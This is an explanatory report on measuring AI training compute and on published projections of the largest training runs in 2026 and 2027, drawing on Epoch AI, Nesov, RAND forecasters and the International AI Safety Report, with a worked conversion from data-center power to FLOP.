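# Projections of the largest AI training runs in 2026 and 2027

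## How training compute is measured, and how it grew up to 2025

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. The runs behind the best-known language models use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Forecasters track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because outsiders can partly see the money, chips and electricity it requires. The largest known run of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). During 2025 and 2026, several companies built data centers that draw around a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Analysts have published estimates of the runs that such sites could support in 2026 and 2027, and most of these estimates fall between 10^27 and 10^28 operations.

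### Units and stages of training

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of models. Many chips fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, counts as two FLOP.

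Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations performed, and chip speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a single H100 running at peak speed would need more than 600 years to repeat the training.

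Halving the number of bits used to represent each number reduces precision but roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Training compute is usually counted without adjusting for precision. Epoch counts operations this way, and so does the European Commission (2025) in its guidelines for determining whether a model crosses the compute thresholds in EU law. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore double its counted training compute on the same chips in the same time. If a projection does not state its number format, its compute figure is ambiguous by a factor of two.

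Since clusters contain different kinds of chip, analysts often convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses speeds from specification sheets, and chips with equal specifications can perform differently in practice.

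Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text and other data. All later training is called post-training. Since 2024, a growing part of post-training has been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, owe much of their ability to RL. Exactly what to count as training compute is contested when training uses RL and the outputs of other models, but pretraining makes up the bulk of most estimates before 2025.

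### Two ways to estimate a run

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of data can simply count the operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the reasoning. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs two FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and costs about twice as much, four FLOP. That makes six per parameter and per token:

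training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. An appendix to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to one such model, Trinity Large. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model above GPT-4, although it used only about a sixteenth of GPT-4's compute.

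The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

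Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is always well below one, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory or over the network, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

GPT-4 can serve as the example. OpenAI has not published the details, but leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined suggest about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. For the A100, an older chip than the H100, the European Commission uses a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s. Ninety-five days are 8.2 million seconds. With a utilisation of one third, the sum is

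25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

and with a utilisation of one half it would be 3 × 10^25.

When developers disclose enough to apply both methods, the two estimates are close. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which they stayed within a factor of two of each other, even where some inputs were guesses. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating compute from hardware usually involves guessing utilisation. Projections of future runs mostly have to rely on hardware, however, because outsiders do not know how many parameters next year's model will have. They can get some idea of the cluster that could train it from satellite images, building permits and chip purchases.

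### How uncertain the figures for closed models are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI rarely publish the inputs to either formula. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" a factor of ten, and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, since the estimate is based on secondhand reports. A compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests, because the label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size).

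Epoch AI has had to infer the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use to answer.

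Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely depending on the method. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and called it its largest yet in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough estimate inferred from benchmarks and only three times the figure for GPT-4. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.6 × 10^26. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed the model "at that next order of magnitude" in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. That fits the hardware figures better, although Chen may have been including gains in efficiency as well as raw compute. The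 hardware estimate seems more believable, because benchmarks will give too low a figure for a model that scores poorly for its size, as many people thought GPT-4.5 did.

### Four to five times a year

Individual errors of this size matter less to a trend that spans many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Compute grows tenfold in a little over 17 months at 5x a year, and in about 20 months at 4x.

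Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The definition doesn't depend on ability, so a huge model counts towards the trend even if it disappoints its users.

Epoch AI arrived at the range of 4–5x a year in 2024 by fitting the data in several ways. The training compute of notable models, meaning those that were influential, widely used or best in their class, grew by 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, it grew faster until about 2018 and by 4.2x a year afterwards. For the ten largest language models, it grew by 5.0x a year after mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Language models' compute grew even faster before 2020, when they were catching up from far behind the largest systems in other fields.

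These rates depend on some judgement calls. The 4.2x figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. Epoch also said it was not confident in its reading of the slowdown. Its most persuasive check started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x or 5x a year from there would reach between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10^25.

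Most of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from putting more chips into each cluster, with longer runs and faster chips also contributing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest runs has grown 2.4x a year and that the power they need has doubled every year.

### The lull after GPT-4

Training compute did not keep growing at this pace after GPT-4. In 2024, developers released an average of about two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 such models, but their training compute clustered around GPT-4's. None of the 2024 releases for which Epoch gave an estimate exceeded 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares some of Epoch's estimates with what growth of 4–5x a year from GPT-4 would have produced by the same date.

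| Model | Released | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | On the 4–5x trend from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | starting point |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1–1.4 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4–1.9 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.0–4.7 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | 3.2–4.9 × 10^26 |
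| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5–9 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 6 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 |

Whether the trend broke depends on whether one looks at the largest runs or at the leading models as a group. The largest runs did not grow for more than a year, then caught up in one jump with Grok 3, which was near the top of the expected range. Grok 4, five months later, was at the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) observed that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Growth of 4x a year would have produced a 32-fold increase over that period.

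The catching-up also depends on a single company, xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls vague. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours would require 57% utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is above the usual range. Some 8-bit training could explain the difference, as could an error in the H100-hours or FLOP figure.

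### Why GPT-5 was a step back

Earlier generations of GPT each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published figures for either model, so outsiders have had to infer both the apparent drop and the reasons for it.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute than pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. By Epoch's rough estimate, the RL techniques behind reasoning models then made it possible to cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques would match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the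 old ones. The exact ratio varies with the benchmark and comes from limited data, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had drawn a similar conclusion in February 2025, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). He said pretraining was not the best use of compute that year, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on most problems.

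Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself mostly because of time pressure. RL on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, and getting the method to work takes many experiments and a supply of suitable tasks that OpenAI may not have had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation).

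Transformer also points to a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (chips such as the A100 and H100) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months to complete that run. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in the time GPT-4 took would need some 800,000 H100s, a much higher count because the target is larger, at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Josh You thought that even the smaller run would tie up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called the idea "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve its users and run experiments. Only xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, seemed large enough to hold such a run on one site, so other companies would have had to link several data centers and lose some efficiency.

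The shortage explains well why nobody else trained a model at 10^27 FLOP in 2025. It explains less well why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained in 2024 on what Epoch estimates was at most 100,000 H100s. The argument from post-training must explain most of that decrease. A third explanation at the time was that scaling up pretraining was no longer worthwhile, and the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 gave this some support. Chen replied that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as its scale predicted. Both could be true if the predicted improvement was real but took more compute than the same improvement through RL.

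There are two reasons to think the lull was temporary. First, Epoch's comparison covers only each model's final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Second, developers could scale up post-training with relatively little compute only for a short time. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and tripling it again would then take about as much compute as tripling pretraining. In 2025, the first buildings of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, were coming online, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

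## What Epoch AI and others projected for 2026 and 2027

Forecasters had to judge whether the lull after GPT-4 was a pause or the start of slower growth. If growth fully returned to the 4–5x trend, the largest runs would use several times 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and well over 10^28 a year later. Most published projections are somewhat lower or reach those levels somewhat later.

### Where the earlier trend would lead

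GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI released it in mid-March 2023, about 3.8 years before the end of December 2026. Over 3.8 years, growth of 4x a year multiplies training compute by 4^3.8 ≈ 194, and growth of 5x a year multiplies it by 5^3.8 ≈ 453:

at 4x a year: 2.1 × 10^25 × 194 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

at 5x a year: 2.1 × 10^25 × 453 ≈ 1 × 10^28 FLOP

One more year of growth gives about 1.6 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. These projections are calculated from Epoch's estimates; Epoch did not publish them. The scenario *AI 2027* gives an early version of its fictional model Agent-2 a training run in late 2026 equal in size to the top of the 2026 range.

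At these growth rates, the same calculation gives only 2 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 for the end of June 2026, so a projection for "2026" without a month could be on the trend or well below it.

Growth could also return to 4–5x a year without catching up to the earlier trend. If it did so from Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the largest runs would reach 4 × 10^27 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 1.6 × 10^28 to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The low ends hardly change, because Grok 4 was already at the bottom of the range, but the high ends fall by more than 40%.

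### The published projections

Some projections are predictions of what will happen. Others, such as Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimate the largest run that power, chips and data would permit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, also considered what is feasible. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, estimated what specific clusters would produce if companies used them in a certain way, first in *Slowdown After 2028* and again in mid-2026.

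Epoch AI has published three forecasts that bear on 2026 and 2027. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above each level of compute. The other two, both from September 2025, are the essay on GPT-5 and GPT-6 and *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Second and Ho (2025). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gives a crowd of forecasters' probability for a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

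| Author | Date | Method | Year projected | FLOP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own calculation | December 2026 | GPT-4 extended at 4–5x a year | End of 2026 | 4 × 10^27 to 1 × 10^28 | Trend target |
| Own calculation | December 2026 | GPT-4 extended at 4–5x a year | End of 2027 | 1.6 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^28 | Trend target |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Limits on power, chips, data and latency | By 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | Feasible maximum |
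| Nesov, *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | Hardware of one large site | Trained in 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | Conditional estimate |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Trends in spending, chips and run length | 2026 | First models above 10^27 | Forecast |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | The same, in three scenarios | 2027, 2028 or 2029 | First models above 10^28 | Forecast |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Argument from post-training and new clusters | GPT-6, no date | More than GPT-4.5 | Forecast |
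| Epoch AI | September 2025 | Construction lead times | After another 1–2 years | No figure; growth slows | Forecast |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | January 2026 | Crowd forecast | Before June 2027 | At least 10^27 | Forecast (86% for a US developer) |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Review of research | Until about 2030 | No figure; current growth can continue | Feasible growth |
| Nesov | Mid-2026 | Power available for pretraining | 2026, 2027, 2028 | 1.3 × 10^27, 6 × 10^27, 2 × 10^28 | Conditional estimate |

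### What would be feasible by 2030

When Epoch did its feasibility study in 2024, the trend stood at about 4x a year, and the aim was to find out whether anything physical would stop it before 2030. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming runs of two to nine months:

- **Power.** Companies were already discussing campuses of 1 to 5 GW, which would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A network of data centers across the United States could draw 2 to 45 GW and reach 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30.
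- **Chips.** Epoch AI expected manufacturers to produce enough for a single run on 100 million H100-equivalents, or 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.
- **Data.** Text, images and video would suffice for somewhere between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP.
- **Latency.** Training steps have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum time, which sets a limit of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

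Epoch estimated a limit of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with power likely to be the first constraint reached. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would reach the limit in late 2029, and growth of 5x a year would reach it in late 2028. The trend could therefore continue through 2026 and 2027 without reaching the limit, since even the highest target for December 2027 is only a quarter of it.

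Epoch mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for such runs, noting only that developers would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues also found that compute per model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without running into fundamental limits on chips or energy. They put the cost of the largest runs at about $500 million in early 2026 and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If such investments failed to bring in revenue, they wrote, growth of 5x a year would slow substantially. Their findings are not entirely independent of Epoch's, because Anson Ho of Epoch helped write their report.

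### Epoch's projection of model counts

Epoch's May 2025 projection covers 2026 and 2027 more directly. It projects how many models will pass each compute threshold, to help regulators who rely on those thresholds. Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year by multiplying the cost of the hardware by its computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run.

The hardware for the largest run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and Epoch projected that this would grow by about 3x a year. It also assumed that computing speed per dollar would grow by 1.3x a year, and that runs would start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute would grow by about 4.4x a year (3 × 1.3 × 1.13), close to the 4.6x that Epoch used for its median scenario.

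The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Epoch inferred the 3x growth in spending from the growth in training compute, rather than measuring it directly. The median scenario therefore assumes that the trend will continue and shows what this would cost.

Epoch checked whether the cost was plausible by adding up the power needed to train every notable model in each year and comparing the total with what would be available. The median scenario for 2026 needs about 1 GW worldwide. AI data centers already had a capacity of 11 GW in 2024, so power does not rule the scenario out. An early version of the median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but Epoch cut this to $200 billion because the power demand was too high. Epoch also asked 13 of its staff to forecast spending on the largest run in 2028, and chose scenarios that roughly agreed with the average forecast.

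The alternative scenarios differ mainly in spending. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters already under construction, then stop increasing their investment because progress disappoints them. In the aggressive one, investors pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030 because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 a year later. The first models above 10^28 arrive in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median scenario and 2029 in the conservative one. The median scenario grows at the historical rate, but it reaches 10^28 later than a trend line extended from GPT-4, which passes that level in late summer 2027 at 4x growth a year and around the start of 2027 at 5x.

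Epoch tested the method on older data and found that its two-year forecasts of the number of models above a threshold were off by five on average at the thresholds it tried. This result is weak evidence of how well the method predicts the size of the largest run, because a forecast can be right about the number of models above 10^25 and still be wrong about the size of the largest one.

### GPT-6 and longer construction times

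In a September 2025 essay, Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5 but gave no figure. GPT-6 could exceed even the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and still be at only about a seventh of the lowest target for December 2026. Epoch also noted that companies had kept building data centers while their training runs stayed small, so the compute they owned had grown relative to the compute they used for a single run. A company could therefore make up for several years of slow growth in training compute in one step.

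Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run short of high-quality pretraining data or of environments for RL (the tasks and scoring programs a model practises on). It also thought growth might return to the old trend only briefly.

Second and Ho's essay, published the same month, gave a reason to expect that. They wrote that lead time, the interval between planning a new AI model and deploying it, lengthens as projects grow. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying $30 million to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $3 billion, it needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. A very large data center with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would probably require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

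Epoch AI summarised this as roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. The delay matters because investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see whether the resulting models make money before deciding on the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer to find out. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing by 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. These numbers are rough, and the essay at one point uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

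The argument applies to all the compute a company owns, and according to the essay, training runs could keep growing by 5x a year for another one to two years if companies gave them a larger share. This cannot go on for long. If spending grows by 2.2x a year and speed per dollar by 1.3x, a company's total computing speed grows by about 2.9x. Training runs that grow by 5x a year then need a share 1.7 times as large each year, unless they also last longer. Starting from a tenth of the company's compute, they would need nearly a third after two years and more than half after three.

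Later evidence has mostly gone against a slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing by 3x a year and Anthropic's by 4x, both faster than the essay's 2.2x. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, the short end of the essay's estimate.

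Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. If training runs also lengthened by 1.4x a year, training compute could grow 4.6x a year. But Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Under known construction plans, the data center record was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and stay there until October 2027, when a site with 2 million should open, followed by one with 3.5 million in November. That is growth of about 2.3x a year from July 2026 to November 2027. If Second and Ho are right about lead times, this is roughly what the start of a slowdown would look like, although a record that depends on a few giant projects will always rise in jumps.

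### Nesov's estimates from hardware

Nesov based the projection on electricity rather than on past growth in training compute or spending. Nesov estimated that a leading AI company would control computing equipment using 1–2 GW of electricity at the end of 2025, 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 10 GW at the end of 2027. Nesov then assumed that the company would use up to about a third of this equipment to pretrain the next year's largest model, for three months at 40% utilisation.

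For a 2027 model this means a 1 GW cluster. Such a cluster could hold about 800,000 compute dies of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Blackwell chip has two.) A die has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and three months are about 7.9 million seconds, so the sum is

800,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

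The table sets the series beside growth of exactly 4x a year from GPT-4, taken each March.

| Model year | Power for pretraining | Chips | Nesov's estimate (FLOP) | 4x a year from GPT-4, each March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 50 MW | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
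| 2026 | 300 MW | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | about 800,000 Blackwell dies | 6 × 10^27 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

From 2026 on, the series almost exactly matches a projection of 4x growth a year. A projection of 5x a year would be about twice as high in 2026 and 2027 and three times as high in 2028. Nesov's figure for 2026 is only a third of the lowest target for that December, largely because the dates differ. A 2026 model in this series runs on hardware that was ready in late 2025. The cluster for the 2027 model should be ready in late 2026. If a company used it at once, a run large enough to meet the December 2026 target would finish a few months late.

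The match with the trend depends partly on the number format. Nesov counts 8-bit operations for every model from 2024 on, because Nvidia designed its next generation of chips, Rubin, to be 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. Earlier chips were only twice as fast. GPT-4 was trained in 16-bit. If its successors had been too, the estimate for 2026 would halve and growth since 2023 would be 3.1x a year. However, the series covers only pretraining, and a company that also uses a lot of compute for RL would have a higher total.

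The least certain input is the power that companies control. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Anthropic would have more than 2 GW by the end of 2026. Nesov took this to mean about 3 GW because Anthropic's computing power had been growing by about 3x a year. For OpenAI, Nesov added the capacity in its contracts with Oracle to an estimated 2 GW at the end of 2025. An error in these totals, or in the share used for pretraining, changes the FLOP figure in proportion.

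Nesov also considered whether there would be enough data, assuming that a developer could collect 200 trillion tokens without repetition. The best use of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP requires about 160 trillion tokens, which is within that limit, but 6 × 10^27 FLOP requires 350 trillion. Nesov has the developer make up half of the shortfall by repeating data and half by making the model larger. The 2027 model then sees its data 1.32 times and has 1.32 times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. The run uses the same number of operations as it would with unlimited data, but they improve the model less. By 2028 the ideal amount of data is 4.5 times the amount available.

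Nesov's earlier estimates were higher. In December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored surprisingly high, Nesov thought companies might build $150 billion training systems in 2026 and 2027, large enough to pretrain a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* projected a much smaller model of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, trained in 2026 on a system like OpenAI's in Abilene. The later series' figure of 6 × 10^27 is closer to a reduction than an increase, because the 4 × 10^27 referred to 16-bit operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, the later cluster would manage only 3 × 10^27, for a model that comes out in 2027.

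SemiAnalysis does not appear to have published its own FLOP projection for 2026 or 2027, but other analysts use its capacity figures. The 11 GW in Epoch's power check came from SemiAnalysis, and Nesov's estimates for the end of the decade start from its forecast of global AI computing power. To convert these gigawatts into training compute, Epoch and Nesov had to add their own assumptions about chips, utilisation, run length and the share of a cluster used by one run.

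### The RAND forecasting question

In September 2025, the research organisation RAND asked its forecasters for separate probabilities that a US developer and a non-US developer would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 86% for a US developer and 56% for a non-US one in late January 2026. The US figure was 76% at the start of December 2025, according to the Initiative, and 81% in the middle of that month.

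Forecasters gave an 86% chance that a training run would reach 10^27 FLOP by the end of May 2027. This was a fairly modest threshold. The trend line from GPT-4 had already passed it between August and December 2025, and reaching it would take only twice the training compute of Grok 4, or growth of just 1.4x a year. The 86% forecast is therefore compatible both with the trend continuing and with growth far below it.

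Some of the remaining doubt may have been about disclosure. RAND would settle the question from a developer's statement or, if there was none, from Epoch's estimate, even if Epoch labelled it speculative. A model could therefore be counted as passing 10^27 FLOP when it hadn't, or pass it without being counted. RAND has since ended the programme and closed the platform to new forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive keeps only scored questions, so this one has no current probability.

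## Turning a data center's power into training FLOP

Nesov converted a gigawatt of electricity into 6 × 10^27 FLOP with a single multiplication, and most projections that start from hardware do something similar. That multiplication combines several factors: the share of announced gigawatts that a company builds, the share of that power left for computing equipment after cooling and electrical losses, the number of chips in the servers, their known peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the length of the run. An error in any factor carries through to the final figure.

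### One gigawatt for 100 days

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through these steps for a hypothetical 10 GW cluster. Epoch filled it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server rack that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws 132 kW. It added 10% for computing equipment outside the servers, then multiplied by 1.35 for cooling and other losses, for a total of about 196 kW per rack. Ten gigawatts would supply about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs, with a combined peak of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they would complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

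A tenth of that cluster is close to the size of the campuses that companies finished in 2026:

| Step | Assumption | Result for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Everything the site can draw | 1,000 MW |
| Power for computing equipment | Divide by 1.35 | 741 MW |
| Power for the server racks | Divide by 1.1 | 673 MW |
| Racks | 132 kW each | 5,100 |
| GPUs | 72 per rack | 367,000 |
| Peak speed | 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
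| Achieved speed | 30% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

So a gigawatt gives roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly above the lowest trend target for December 2026 and about half the highest. Nesov's figure for a gigawatt is a third higher, almost entirely because Nesov assumes 40% utilisation instead of 30%. Nesov also assumes slightly more chips and a slightly shorter run, but these differences cancel out.

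The peak speed in the table is for 8-bit numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, a Blackwell GPU peaks at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit, so in 16-bit the same gigawatt would give only 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database also uses 8-bit speeds, because as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 720 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole rack in 8-bit and 360 × 10^15 in 16-bit, but both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Frontier training generally doesn't use sparsity, so both figures have to be halved. The 360 × 10^15 that Epoch's study uses for the rack is the halved 8-bit figure, not Nvidia's 16-bit one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts OpenAI's Abilene campus at more than 250 times the computing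 power of GPT-4's cluster, but this compares an 8-bit speed for Abilene with a 16-bit speed for GPT-4's cluster. With both in 16-bit, the ratio is about 130.

### Announced power and installed power

Public announcements are a poor starting point for this calculation. In April 2026, news outlets reported that half of the data center capacity due in the United States that year would be late or cancelled. Their source was the research firm Sightline Climate, which had estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) replied that two companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about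 1% over the previous six months.

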